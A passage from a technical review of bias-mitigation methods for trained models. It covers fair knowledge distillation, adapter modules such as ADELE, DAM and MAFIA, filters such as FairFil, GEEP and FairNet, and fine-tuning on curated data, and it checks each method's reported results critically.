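MFD was fairer than the teacher on all three datasets and at least slightly more accurate. On CelebA, it narrowed the accuracy gap between the sexes more by raising accuracy for the worse-served sex than by lowering it for the better-served one. Averaged over the two classes, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 77.4% for the worse-served sex and fell from 88.9% to 82.9% for the better-served sex. These figures can be calculated from the overall accuracy and DEO_A (21.04 for the teacher and 5.46 for MFD) because the CelebA test set has equal numbers in every combination of sex and label.

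The evidence for using the teacher is much weaker. On CIFAR-10S, MFD-F came within a third of a point of MFD in accuracy and a tenth of a point in DEO_M. On CelebA, MFD-F was clearly fairer than MFD and only 0.3 points less accurate overall, and it was more accurate than MFD for the worse-served sex, at 78.6%. Balanced sampling alone achieved about 96% of MFD's reduction in DEO_M on CIFAR-10S and a slightly larger reduction than MFD on CelebA.

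UTKFace is the exception, because balanced sampling barely helped there. MFD-F was two points less accurate than the teacher, and its DEO_M, the largest gap between racial groups, stayed at 35 points. With a teacher, accuracy recovered and DEO_M fell to 28.50, which is still a large gap. UTKFace has twelve combinations of race and age band to balance, compared with four in CelebA, and far fewer pictures. A stable target from the teacher may help more when each group has few examples, although one dataset is not enough to establish that.

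Another variant, MFD-K, matched the student's overall features to the teacher's without regard to group, and lowered DEO_M by only 0.8 to 1.5 points. Imitating the teacher therefore does little for fairness unless the loss also brings the groups' features closer together. With a loss that did so, imitating the teacher made little difference on CIFAR-10S, slightly raised accuracy but somewhat reduced fairness on CelebA, and improved both on UTKFace.

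Jung and colleagues also combined plain distillation with adversarial training, which penalises the student when a second network can guess the protected attribute from its output. On CelebA, this combination beat MFD on both measures, with 80.31% accuracy and a DEO_M of 4.05. But on UTKFace it cut accuracy to 69.48%, and on CIFAR-10S it left DEO_M at 33.25, worse than the teacher's. The results support their claim that MFD's advantage is consistency.

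### Students can inherit or amplify bias

Training a student from a biased teacher can go wrong in two ways, according to *Improving Group Fairness in Knowledge Distillation via Laplace Approximation of Early Exits* (Fasth and Singh, 2025). The student may inherit the bias, because it learns from probabilities that already contain it. It may also amplify the bias, because a smaller network has fewer layers and depends more on simple, superficial features, which often have spurious links to the label.

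In the MFD experiments, plain distillation raised accuracy on every dataset but also raised DEO_M by 0.7 to 2.8 points. These increases are small, and the researchers chose the settings for plain distillation based on accuracy, not fairness.

Stronger evidence comes from combining plain distillation with balanced sampling. Adding the teacher's outputs raised DEO_M from 7.13 to 20.37 on CIFAR-10S and from 5.22 to 8.27 on CelebA, undoing part of the bias reduction from balanced sampling. On UTKFace, where balanced sampling had achieved little, DEO_M fell by one point. In their survey, Parraga and colleagues warn of such a conflict, in which one loss term trains the student to copy the teacher and the other trains it to differ.

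Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) studied the problem on a larger scale in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* They trained some teachers in the ordinary way and others with eight debiasing methods, then distilled them into students of various sizes, using two families of text networks and two of image networks. Most of this work concerns spurious correlations in general, such as the link between a bird and its background, and only one of the four datasets, CelebA, shows people. They measured the spurious gap, which is performance on ordinary test data minus performance on hard data where the spurious correlation does not hold. For images, the hard data was the group on which the network performed worst.

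Students generally had larger spurious gaps than their teachers. They also did no better on the hard data than networks of the same size trained with the same debiasing method but no teacher. Distillation improved results mainly on ordinary test data. Cheng and colleagues found that the internal features of students and teachers matched less well on the hard examples than on the ordinary ones in the middle and later layers.

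A larger teacher did not reliably help. For the smallest students, one increase in teacher size raised the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points under ordinary training. Debiasing transferred best between networks of similar size, which supports MFD's use of a teacher and student of the same size. However, MFD also matches features, while Cheng and colleagues mainly studied distillation from outputs, so their results are not direct evidence about MFD.

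They propose three remedies, which reduced the average difference between the spurious gaps of teachers and students from 12.7 points to the following values:

- 8.2 points with better training data, which for images meant equal numbers from every group
- 9.9 points with gradual distillation, in which each student becomes the teacher of a slightly smaller one
- 11.5 points when the student started from the teacher's weights, or from its first few layers if it was smaller

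The order of these remedies is more informative than the numbers. Students scored on average 5.1 points below their teachers on ordinary data and 7.3 points below them on hard data, which would widen the gap by only 2.2 points, not 12.7. Improving the data worked best, and for the text tasks the researchers trained both the teacher and the student on the improved data. Balancing the data also accounted for most of the improvement in two of the MFD tests. Distillation becomes a form of fine-tuning when a same-size student starts from the teacher's weights.

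Another remedy is to vary the teacher's weight across training examples. Fasth and Singh build on DeDiER, a method that Tiwari and colleagues published in 2024. DeDiER attaches a small classifier to the student's early layers and finds training examples that this classifier misclassifies with high confidence, a sign that the student relies on a shortcut. It then gives the teacher's outputs extra weight on those examples. The method needs no labels for the protected attribute, but it assumes that the teacher is right where the early layers are wrong. If the teacher relies on the same shortcut, the extra weight reinforces the student's bias.

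Fasth and Singh replaced the confidence measure with an estimate of uncertainty and tested the method on one dataset, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The student reached 83.5% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the teacher. Fasth and Singh report only average accuracy, so it is unclear whether accuracy improved for the worst-served group.

### When distillation makes a student fairer

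Mohammadshahi and Ioannou reached a more favourable conclusion about plain distillation. They distilled larger networks into smaller ones at different temperatures, on two tasks that involved people. One was detecting smiles in CelebA, with age as the protected attribute. The other was detecting toxic social media posts in HateXplain, where the groups depended on whether a post concerned gender or race. Their fairness measure is equivalent to DEO_M for a task with two classes, and the table gives it in per cent.

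| Task and attribute | Teacher | Small network trained alone | Student, T = 1 | Student, T = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, age | 4.69 | 6.11 | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Toxic posts, gender | 1.63 | 4.79 | 4.35 | 1.28 |
| Toxic posts, race | 1.13 | 6.41 | 6.18 | 2.99 |

Every student was fairer than the small network trained alone, and on toxic posts about gender, the student was even fairer than its teacher. Higher temperatures made students fairer, but this trend did not hold at temperatures of 20 to 40, where the teacher's outputs are almost uniform and carry little information.

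Results on ImageNet suggest that temperature matters because a moderately high one makes the student more like the teacher in its strengths and weaknesses. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou counted the classes, out of 1,000, on which the student's accuracy, relative to its overall accuracy, differed significantly from the teacher's. With one pair of networks, the count fell from 314 at a temperature of 2 to 86 at a temperature of 10. About 50 classes would differ by chance at their significance threshold.

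That resemblance helps only if the teacher is fairer than the student would be if trained alone. In all three rows of the table, the large teacher was much fairer than the small network trained alone, so closer imitation improved the student. In the MFD experiments, teacher and student had the same architecture, and the teacher was no fairer than the student would have been alone. The findings are therefore compatible, though imitation alone doesn't explain how a student can become fairer than its teacher.

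The temperature results are of limited use to a company with a badly biased model, because the least fair teacher in the table had a gap of less than 5 points, compared with 21.81 for the CelebA teacher in the MFD tests. Raising the temperature might transfer a large bias more faithfully, which these experiments did not test.

### Counterfactual role reversal for language models

If the teacher's outputs are biased, engineers can correct them before using them to train the student. Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022) did this for a language model in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*. A language model generates text one word, or part of a word, at a time by assigning a probability to every possible continuation. A biased model assigns "nurse" a much higher probability after "She works as a" than after "He works as a".

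The method swaps the gendered words in each training sentence, using a dictionary of pairs such as "mother" and "father". It then runs the teacher on the original and swapped sentences and combines the two sets of word probabilities into one target for the student.

| Next word | After "She" | After "He" | Larger value, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 60% | 10% | 40% | 35% |
| engineer | 10% | 60% | 40% | 35% |
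| writer | 30% | 30% | 20% | 30% |

The researchers tried taking the larger of the two probabilities for each word and rescaling the results to add up to 100%, which keeps any word that was likely in either version. A plain average is less extreme. They also tried averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and swapping the two sets.

Correcting the target fixes only one part of the loss, because the other part still rewards the student for predicting the next word in the original text, where women may be nurses more often than men. Gupta and colleagues therefore also added the swapped sentences to the training data. In a check of 500 swapped texts, 22 contained errors.

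The teacher was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and most of the students had half as many layers. The researchers gave the models 10,195 sentence openings about professions, such as "An animator is an artist who", then counted the continuations that mentioned mostly men and those that mentioned mostly women. The equitability ratio divides the smaller count by the larger one, so 1 means equal numbers. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

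| Model | Equitability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.561 | 25.17 |
| Smaller student, plain distillation | 0.492 | 40.88 |
| Smaller student, corrected targets only | 0.565 | 41.11 |
| Smaller student, swapped data only | 0.748 | 40.93 |
| Smaller student, both | 0.901 | 41.73 |
| Same-size student, corrected targets only | 0.489 | 26.97 |
| Same-size student, both | 0.884 | 27.61 |
| Teacher fine-tuned on swapped data | 0.899 | 28.56 |

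The corrected targets in the table use the larger of each pair of probabilities. Plain distillation made the small student less balanced than its teacher, in line with the warnings about amplification. Correcting the targets alone brought the student back only to the teacher's level. Adding swapped data improved balance more, and doing both improved it most.

Training a same-size student on corrected targets without swapped data was worse than no repair. A student trained with both did well, but ordinary fine-tuning of the teacher on the swapped sentences gave equally balanced results. Distillation had a small advantage in perplexity, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the extra information in the teacher's probabilities. The same fine-tuning also worked on a small model after plain distillation, giving an equitability of 0.869. The corrected targets are therefore a useful addition to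 the swapped data, but not the main source of the improvement.

Equitability is also a narrow measure, because a model could mention men and women equally often and still describe them differently. Gupta and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from their biographies, using each language model's internal features and keeping the model's weights fixed. The improvement did not carry over to this task. The average difference between men and women in how often the classifier predicted the right profession was 0.100 for the plain student and 0.102 for the repaired one. Deleting words such as "he" and "she" from the biographies cut the difference to about 0.066. Tests of gender associations in the models' features gave mixed results, and some associations grew stronger after the repair. In preliminary tests on race, the method reduced bias less than it did for gender.

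### Separate teachers for separate groups

In *Fair Distillation*, Masroor, Hassan and colleagues (2024) deliberately train biased teachers. A single model for everyone has to compromise between groups, so their method, FairDi, trains a specialist teacher for each group and then combines the specialists in one student. They developed it for medical images, such as chest X-rays and photographs of moles.

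The training has three steps:

1. The researchers train a complete network on all the patients, with a fairness method that gives more weight to difficult images and to groups whose losses differ from the overall pattern.
2. They freeze its backbone and train a new final layer for each group, using only that group's images. These are the teachers.
3. They train another final layer on everyone's images. For each patient, it learns from the teacher for that patient's group.

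The last step gives 95% of the weight to matching the teacher's softened outputs and 5% to the fairness method from the first step. The teachers are needed only in training, so the finished student doesn't need a patient's sex or race as input.

Masroor and colleagues tested FairDi on eleven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, measuring performance by AUC, where 1 is a perfect score. FairDi's average AUC was 0.914, compared with 0.898 for the fairness method from the first step and 0.849 for ordinary training. For the worse-served group, FairDi averaged 0.905, compared with 0.882 and 0.808. The average gap between groups was 0.017, compared with 0.025 and 0.059.

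Results by sex on two datasets show how much the teachers contributed. The "before" results are from the end of the first step, and the "after" results are from the finished student.

| Dataset | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin) | 0.9276 | 0.9554 | 0.9287 | 0.9553 | 0.0011 | 0.00003 |
| PAPILA (eyes) | 0.9471 | 0.9508 | 0.9186 | 0.9857 | 0.0285 | 0.0349 |

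Distillation raised accuracy for both sexes on both datasets. On HAM10000, the gap between them was already negligible before distillation. On PAPILA, distillation widened the gap slightly, because men gained much more than women and overtook them. Most of the improvement in fairness came from the first step, replacing the ordinary loss with the fairness method, which had already cut the PAPILA gap from 0.15 to 0.0285. The specialist teachers mainly raised accuracy, and a rise for both sexes may matter more to patients than a difference of 0.006 in the gap.

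FairDi is also an unusual case of repair because it doesn't start from a biased model already in use. It trains its own network with a fairness method from the outset, although its second and third steps could start from a biased model. The student shares the teachers' frozen backbone and has only about 500 new weights. It is trained by distillation, but only its final layer changes.

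## Attaching a fairness module and leaving the model frozen

Engineers can also freeze a biased model and train only a small module attached to it. The main argument for this approach is that frozen weights keep what they have learned. Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, object to repairs that update every weight because they take a lot of computation and risk catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains further.

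An operator can also switch a module off. *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* (Kumar, Lesota and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a search engine that should ignore gender when someone asks how to become a CEO, but use it when someone asks about early symptoms of pregnancy. One model with a switchable module can handle both queries well, whereas an operator whose debiasing method overwrites the weights would have to store and run two complete models.

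Separate modules can also correct for different attributes, so a company can add one for religion without redoing its work on gender. In *MAFIA*, Jain, Sathe and colleagues (2024) expect this to suit large firms where several product teams share one base model.

Freezing the weights prevents forgetting only in the sense that removing the module restores the original model. While the module is attached, the model may perform worse because the module changes the features that later layers receive.

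### How an adapter works

The most common module is the adapter. Most of the experiments with adapters used BERT, a language model from Google that learns by predicting hidden words in a text. Its standard version, BERT-Base, has twelve layers and represents each word, or part of a word, by 768 numbers. Lauscher and colleagues placed one adapter in each layer, which computes

Adapter(h, r) = U · g(D · h) + r

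Here r is the output of the layer's last processing step, and h is the same output after normalisation, which rescales it. The adapter works as follows:

1. The matrix D compresses the 768 numbers in h to 48.
2. The function g changes each of the 48 numbers separately, for instance by setting negative ones to zero.
3. The matrix U expands the result to 768 numbers again.
4. The adapter adds this correction to r.

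Suppose a word has only three features, the bottleneck has size 1, and h and r are equal. Let D be (1, −1, 0), let U be (−0.5, 0.5, 0), and let g set negative numbers to zero. For a word with features (2, 0, 1), D · h is 2, the correction is (−1, 1, 0), and the output is (1, 1, 1). For a word with features (0, 2, 1), D · h is −2, g sets it to zero, and the features don't change. The adapter evens out the first two features only when the first is larger.

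Each adapter has two matrices of 768 × 48 weights, or 73,728 weights in total. Putting one adapter in each of the twelve layers adds 884,736 weights, about 0.8% of BERT-Base's 110 million.

### Training an adapter on gender-swapped text

An adapter's fairness depends on its training, not its formula. Lauscher and colleagues used swapped sentences to train the adapters in their method, ADELE, much as Gupta and colleagues later used them for distillation. Lauscher's team took a third of the text in English Wikipedia and a collection of books and swapped gendered words using 193 pairs such as "actor" and "actress". They kept both the original and the swapped sentences, about 105 million in total. The adapters then learned to predict hidden words in these sentences while BERT's weights stayed frozen. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for fairness in language processing, includes an implementation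 of ADELE.

The researchers measured gender bias in five ways:

- **Professions:** how much more strongly the model links a profession to a male word than to a female one, over 2,700 sentence pairs. Zero means no difference.
- **Completions:** how many likely completions two sentences share when one has a man's name and the other a woman's, as in "John studied ___ at college".
- **Similarity:** how differently the model rates the similarity of "A man is walking" and "A nurse is walking" when "woman" replaces "man".
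- **Inference:** how often the model recognises that "a woman bought a car" neither implies nor contradicts "a physician bought a car".
- **Word associations:** how much more closely male words than female ones are linked to science rather than art. A negative score means that the link runs the other way.

| Measure | BERT | BERT with ADELE |
|---|---|---|
| Professions, average bias | 1.33 | 0.39 |
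| Completions in common | 81.1% | 88.6% |
| Similarity, average difference | 0.313 | 0.121 |
| Inference, correct "neutral" answers | 1.0% | 12.7% |
| Word associations | 0.79 | −0.98 |
| Accuracy on ordinary inference questions | 84.8% | 84.1% |

Four of the five measures improved, while ordinary inference accuracy fell by 0.6 points. But the model with the adapter still answered 87% of the inference questions about gender and occupation incorrectly. On word associations, BERT's original bias was not statistically significant, and the adapter replaced it with a larger bias in the opposite direction. Training on swapped words includes nothing to stop the adapter from changing a particular association once it reaches zero.

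Some of the effect also carried over to German. When Lauscher and colleagues attached English-trained adapters to a multilingual version of BERT, the professions score fell from 0.81 to 0.30 in English and from 1.10 to 0.67 in German.

The inference result was probably weak because the researchers had trained the whole model, adapters included, on ordinary inference questions before the test. After 10,000 training questions, the repaired model was still much fairer than plain BERT, but after 25,000 it had lost most of that advantage, an effect they called fairness forgetting. Using an adapter preserves BERT's old knowledge only while BERT is frozen, and the adapter's debiasing can be lost if later training changes the adapter.

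To fix this, they froze the debiasing adapters as well and trained a second set of adapters on top for the inference task. The share of correct "neutral" answers rose to 55.7%, while ordinary accuracy fell to 81.3%. The comparison doesn't include a frozen BERT with only a task adapter, so some of the improvement may come from training fewer weights on the inference questions, which could itself leave the model less dependent on gender.

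### Separate modules for separate attributes

In ADELE's stacked arrangement, the task adapter learns from the output of the debiasing adapter below it. Removing the lower adapter would change the upper one's input, so the operator can't simply unplug it. Kumar and colleagues designed Debiasing with Adapter Modules (DAM) to avoid this dependence. The adapters in DAM sit side by side, and training has three stages:

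1. A task adapter learns the task, such as predicting someone's profession from a biography.
2. One debiasing adapter for each protected attribute learns to hide that attribute through adversarial training, against a second network that tries to guess it from the features.
3. With all the adapters frozen, a fusion layer learns how much weight to give each adapter's output, using the task loss and the debiasing losses together.

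To switch the repair off, the operator uses the task adapter's output and skips the fusion layer.

Kumar and colleagues measured leakage, meaning how well a new classifier could guess the protected attribute from the finished model's features. They used about 430,000 biographies without names or pronouns, 62,000 tweets labelled for hate speech, and 200,000 tweets used to predict whether the author mentioned another user. The race labels for the hate-speech tweets were artificial and based on dialect. The table gives results for BERT-Base in per cent, with task accuracy before leakage. Random guessing would give 50% leakage for gender and dialect, and 20% for the five age groups.

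| Design | Biographies: task / gender | Hate speech: task / dialect | Mentions: task / gender / age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task adapter only | 84.84 / 67.80 | 82.25 / 95.89 | 92.34 / 70.00 / 42.93 |
| One adapter for task and debiasing | 84.40 / 60.94 | 83.30 / 77.97 | 89.91 / 52.92 / 21.79 |
| DAM | 84.86 / 58.93 | 84.76 / 73.54 | 92.44 / 51.58 / 21.95 |

DAM reduced leakage on every task without lowering accuracy. For gender and age together, a single adapter hid both attributes almost as well as DAM's separate modules but lost 2.4 points of task accuracy. With a much smaller version of BERT, the separate modules also hid both attributes better. Dialect remained easy to detect in every design.

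A model can have low leakage and still perform worse for some groups. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly ensure equal performance across groups, which DEO and worst-group accuracy measure.

DAM is also much larger than ADELE. For BERT-Base, it has 24.8 million trained weights, more than a fifth as many as the model. Most of these are probably in the fusion layers, since three 768 × 768 matrices in each of the model's twelve layers would hold 21.2 million.

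An operator may want only a partial correction. *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters* (Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues) presents ConGater, a module whose strength the operator can adjust while the model is in use.

### When modules interfere with one another

The MAFIA experiments suggest that modules for different attributes are not independent enough for a company to build a collection of them and attach whichever it needs without further training.

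Jain and colleagues trained separate adapters on swapped text for gender, race, religion and profession. To get word pairs less centred on the United States, they drew terms from Wikidata, a public database, asked a language model to suggest a counterpart for each, and discarded rare words. This gave 156 pairs for race and 86 for religion, compared with 7 and 6 in an earlier set. MAFIA then joins the four frozen adapters with a trainable fusion layer and adds a task adapter on top.

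The task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The researchers measured how well the model's ratings correlated with human ratings, and how much the model's ratings changed when a sentence mentioned a different gender, race or religion.

| Modules on BERT | Correlation with human ratings | Gender gap | Race gap | Religion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
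| Gender adapter | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Race adapter | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Religion adapter | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| One adapter for all four | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| MAFIA | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Each single-attribute adapter narrowed its target gap, but the race adapter also halved the gender gap and nearly tripled the religion gap. Testing it only for race would not have revealed either effect.

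The single adapters also badly hurt performance on the task. Models that used them gave most sentence pairs similar ratings, which by itself shrinks the gaps. In a separate test, BERT with the gender adapter preferred a meaningful word to a meaningless one 70.4% of the time, down from 84.2% without it. Freezing BERT's weights therefore did not preserve the combined model's ability.

MAFIA avoided most of this damage and narrowed all three gaps. Its higher correlation may come partly from the extra weights in the fusion layer, which had to be trained on the task data. The baseline was also weak, since BERT reached about 0.89 on the same task when Lauscher and colleagues trained all its weights.

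### Modules after and before the model

An engineer who cannot insert layers into a network may still be able to process its output. *FairFil* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2021) does this for encoders, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers for other programs to use. A small network f turns the frozen encoder's output z for a sentence into a filtered version d = f(z).

The training starts from pairs of sentences, such as "He is good at playing his basketball" and the same sentence with "She" and "her". Call their filtered versions d and d′. The filter learns to make d and d′ easy to match with each other and hard to match with other sentences. For a batch of N pairs, with a learned function s that scores how well two vectors match, it maximises

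I_match = (1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(s(d_i, d′_i)) / ( (1/N) Σ_j exp(s(d_i, d′_j)) ) ]

If the filter gave every sentence the same output, all the scores would be equal and I_match would be zero. With four pairs, a score of 3 for each correct match and 0 for each wrong one, I_match is 1.25, close to its maximum of log 4, or 1.39. To reach a high I_match, the filter has to keep the meaning that distinguishes one sentence from another. Keeping the difference between "he" and "she" does not raise I_match, because the two sentences in a pair do not share it.

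A second term, I_word, estimates how much d reveals about the gendered words in the original sentence. The complete loss is

loss = −I_match + β · I_word

where β sets the weight of the second term. The researchers report that FairFil reduced bias more than an earlier method, Sent-Debias, which subtracts a few fixed directions from the encoder's output, and that it also preserved more of the sentences' meaning.

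FairFil treats gendered words as the only source of bias in a sentence. Both sentences in a pair mention basketball, so training does not push the filter to remove any association between basketball and men. That association could still affect, for example, a later program that ranks job applicants by their hobbies.

A module can also change the model's input. *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Fatemi, Xing and colleagues, 2021) introduces GEnder Equality Prompt (GEEP), which replaces the embeddings of profession words such as "nurse". An embedding is the list of numbers a language model stores for each word or part of a word. GEEP gives the profession words new embeddings with random starting values and trains only those. The old embeddings stay in the model unused, along with any gender associations they had acquired.

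The researchers used RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and trained the new embeddings on 6.1 gigabytes of Wikipedia sentences about professions, in original and gender-swapped versions. For comparison, they trained all of RoBERTa's weights on the same text. They tested the models on Winogender, where the task is to identify which person a pronoun refers to in sentences about professions, and measured forgetting with eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of general language ability.

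| Test | RoBERTa | All weights trained | GEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender | 50.9 | 57.3 | 64.5 |
| GLUE average | 86.5 | 80.2 | 83.3 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 64.1 | 38.9 | 50.5 |
| Inference, small training set | 78.4 | 60.2 | 68.7 |
| Inference, large training set | 87.7 | 87.2 | 87.7 |

GEEP was fairer than full training and lost 3.2 points on GLUE instead of 6.3. Freezing therefore does not prevent all forgetting. Fatemi and colleagues attribute the loss to discarding the old profession embeddings and learning new ones from less text. Scores hardly fell under either method on tasks with large training sets, probably because the model could relearn from the task what it had lost. GEEP changes only the embeddings of the professions on its list, so a sentence that describes someone who "looks after patients on a ward" without calling them a nurse still uses the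 original embeddings.

Fairness-aware adversarial perturbation, a method from 2022, trains a generator that adds a faint pattern to each photograph before a frozen classifier receives it. Through adversarial training, the generator learns patterns that hide the protected attribute in the classifier's internal features while leaving the classifier's answer correct. The operator can then run the generator in front of a deployed classifier. Training the generator is harder than running it, because the training signal normally has to pass back through the classifier, and an engineer who can only submit pictures and receive answers cannot compute that signal directly.

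### Correcting only some inputs

A module that changes every input can harm people whom the model already served well. *FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) therefore adds a LoRA correction that switches on only for some inputs. A small detector uses the model's intermediate features to estimate the probability that an input belongs to the disadvantaged group. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the model uses the corrected weights W + BA for its final answer. Otherwise it uses W alone. Because the correction has to stay separate from W, FairNet is an add-on module and not a form of fine-tuning.

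To train the correction, the researchers took the average features of the better-served group in each class. For each example from the disadvantaged group, the loss is

loss = max(0, distance to its own class's average − distance to another class's average + margin)

A photograph of a blond man would move towards the average of the other men and away from the average of the women. FairNet compares individual examples with averages, whereas MFD compares whole distributions of features, so FairNet may leave differences in how widely the groups are spread.

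The title of the paper promises fairness "without Performance Loss", and Zhou and colleagues derive a condition for it. Let p be the disadvantaged group's share of the population. TPR is the share of that group that the detector correctly flags, and FPR is the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. The change in overall accuracy is

ΔP = (1 − p) · FPR · (change for the majority) + p · TPR · (change for the disadvantaged group)

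Overall accuracy does not fall if

TPR / FPR ≥ ((1 − p) / p) × (majority's loss / disadvantaged group's gain)

Suppose the disadvantaged group is 15% of the population, and that if the correction were applied to everyone, the majority would lose 2 points and the group would gain 8. The right side is then (85/15) × (2/8), or about 1.4, so the detector must flag members of the group at least 1.4 times as often as other people.

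This derivation assumes that the correction helps the people the detector flags as much as it would help their whole group. But if the detector misses unusual members of the group, and the model also performs worst on them, the actual gain will be smaller than the formula predicts.

The researchers tested the method on CelebA and on MultiNLI, a collection of inference questions. For CelebA, the network predicted whether someone was male, and the groups depended on whether the person had blond hair. For MultiNLI, the groups depended on whether a sentence contained a negation such as "not". Neither blond hair nor negation is a protected attribute. The table gives overall accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

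| Version | Group labels | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 95.8 / 77.9 | 82.6 / 67.3 |
| FairNet | none | 95.8 / 82.3 | 82.5 / 73.1 |
| FairNet | some, in training | 95.9 / 86.5 | 82.6 / 76.5 |
| FairNet | all, in training and use | 95.9 / 88.2 | 82.6 / 78.5 |
| Correction always on | some, in training | 94.1 / 86.7 | 81.0 / 77.2 |

The claim holds for overall accuracy, which never fell by more than 0.1 points in the three FairNet versions. The last row shows that the detector prevented a larger drop. Without it, overall accuracy fell by 1.6 to 1.8 points, while the worst group did about as well. However, the best results come from a version that needs no trained detector because the operator supplies each person's group while the model is in use. A hiring screen that worked this way would have to record every applicant's sex and use different weights for men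 and women.

Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to changes within groups. Zhou and colleagues define the worst group by hair colour alone, but their figures fit a smaller group better. About 15% of CelebA photographs show blond people, so a gain of 10.3 points for all of them should have raised overall accuracy by about 1.5 points. It rose by 0.1, as one would expect if the gain were only for blond men, who make up less than 1% of the training pictures.

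On HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, the researchers corrected first for race and then for gender, using a separate module for each. With BERT-Base, the average gap in error rates fell from 20.1 to 9.8 points for race and from 12.9 to 8.2 for gender, while accuracy went from 79.8% to 79.7%. With DistilBERT, a smaller model, the gender gap in error rates also fell, from 11.3 to 7.4 points. But the gender gap in how often the model made a positive prediction, whether right or wrong, rose from 7.4 to 12.9 points, which moved the model further from demographic parity.

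### What happens when the detector errs

If FairNet's detector misses someone in the disadvantaged group, that person gets the original biased model, and if it flags someone outside the group, that person gets a correction they did not need. Zhou and colleagues tested both kinds of error on CelebA by training the detector on increasingly random group labels and by changing its threshold.

| Detector | Group members flagged | Others flagged | Accuracy | Worst group |
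|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 94.1% | 3.5% | 95.9% | 86.2% |
| 40% noise | 78.5% | 4.8% | 95.8% | 85.0% |
| 80% noise | 51.2% | 7.2% | 95.7% | 81.2% |
| 100% noise | 9.1% | 8.0% | 95.7% | 77.8% |
| Low threshold (0.2) | 98.8% | 18.7% | 95.4% | 86.9% |
| Flags everyone | 100% | 100% | 94.1% | 87.1% |
| Flags no one | 0% | 0% | 95.8% | 77.9% |

With a useless detector, the results were almost the same as before the repair. This is an advantage over a faulty change to the weights, which would affect everyone. But the noisy detectors rarely flagged anyone wrongly, so they mainly tested the effect of missed cases. The rows with a low threshold show the effect of false alarms, which lowered accuracy by up to 1.8 points when the detector flagged everyone.

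The failure is also hard to notice from overall accuracy, which fell by only 0.2 points while the worst group lost all its improvement. An operator would have to keep measuring worst-group accuracy after release, particularly if users began to differ from the people in the training data.

### Can a small module correct a large model?

The main objection to this approach is that a small module may be too weak. Bias can be spread across all of a network's layers, while an adapter with a bottleneck of 48 can move a word's features in at most 48 independent directions per layer, out of 768 in BERT-Base. Adapters with the same bottleneck also make up a smaller share of larger models. In a model with 32 layers, a hidden size of 4,096 and 7 billion weights, they would hold 12.6 million weights, less than 0.2% of the total.

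Some results favor modules. On the professions test, ADELE's average bias of 0.39 was far below the 1.11 and 1.20 of two larger BERT models whose makers had changed all the weights. *Fair and Argumentative Language Modeling for Computational Argumentation* (2022) reports that adapters reduced measured bias in BERT and GPT-2 from statistically significant to non-significant, except in GPT-2 with adapters trained on Wikipedia. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) found that adapters were consistently the most effective lightweight method against gender bias.

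Bias may remain even when a test result is non-significant, since a small test may fail to detect it. Still, several of the failures came from changing too much. ADELE reversed the association between men and science, and the single-attribute adapters in the MAFIA experiments severely disrupted the sentence ratings. In those cases the module could change the model's behavior but had no training signal for what to preserve.

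Engineers can also give a module more capacity, as DAM does, but this gives up some of the savings that made modules attractive. The case for very small modules is weakest for today's large language models, because most of these experiments used networks with around a hundred million weights. An adapter that can correct BERT's pronouns may not correct a chat model that expresses the same stereotype in a long answer.

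## Adjusting the weights the model already has

Fine-tuning continues training the biased model. It requires no student model, and the finished model keeps its architecture, so it runs at the same speed and works with the same software. Wang, Wu and He (2024) stress this advantage in *FairIF* because many companies rely on standard architectures, and adding a branch for fairness can lower performance or make the model harder to tune.

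Fine-tuning can also change any weight in the network, so in principle it can address a bias in any part of the model. An adapter can only correct the features that a frozen layer produces, and a rule that alters final decisions, such as the random adjustment of the hiring screen, has even less information to use.

Adjusting a model's existing weights makes it easier to damage its other abilities, so most methods restrict the change, for instance by training only a few weights or by penalising distance from the original model. The methods differ mainly in whether they use new training data, a new objective or people's preferences to change the weights.

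### Training on a small curated dataset

The simplest approach is to continue ordinary training on text that treats groups evenly. Gira, Zhang and Lee (2022), in *Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models via Efficient Fine-Tuning*, did this with the smallest GPT-2. Their training set of only 3,680 sentences combined two existing collections. WinoBias describes professions with male and female pronouns equally often, and CrowS-Pairs matches each stereotyped sentence with a nearly identical one about a different group.

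The researchers tested the models on StereoSet, which asks a model to fill a gap with a stereotyped word, a word that goes against the stereotype, or a meaningless one. The language score L is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful word. The stereotype score S is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotyped word to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. A combined score runs up to 100:

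combined score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

| Weights trained | Share of the model | Language score | Stereotype score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91.11 | 61.93 | 69.37 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.03% | 92.32 | 61.24 | 71.57 |
| The same, plus position embeddings | 0.66% | 92.31 | 61.04 | 71.93 |
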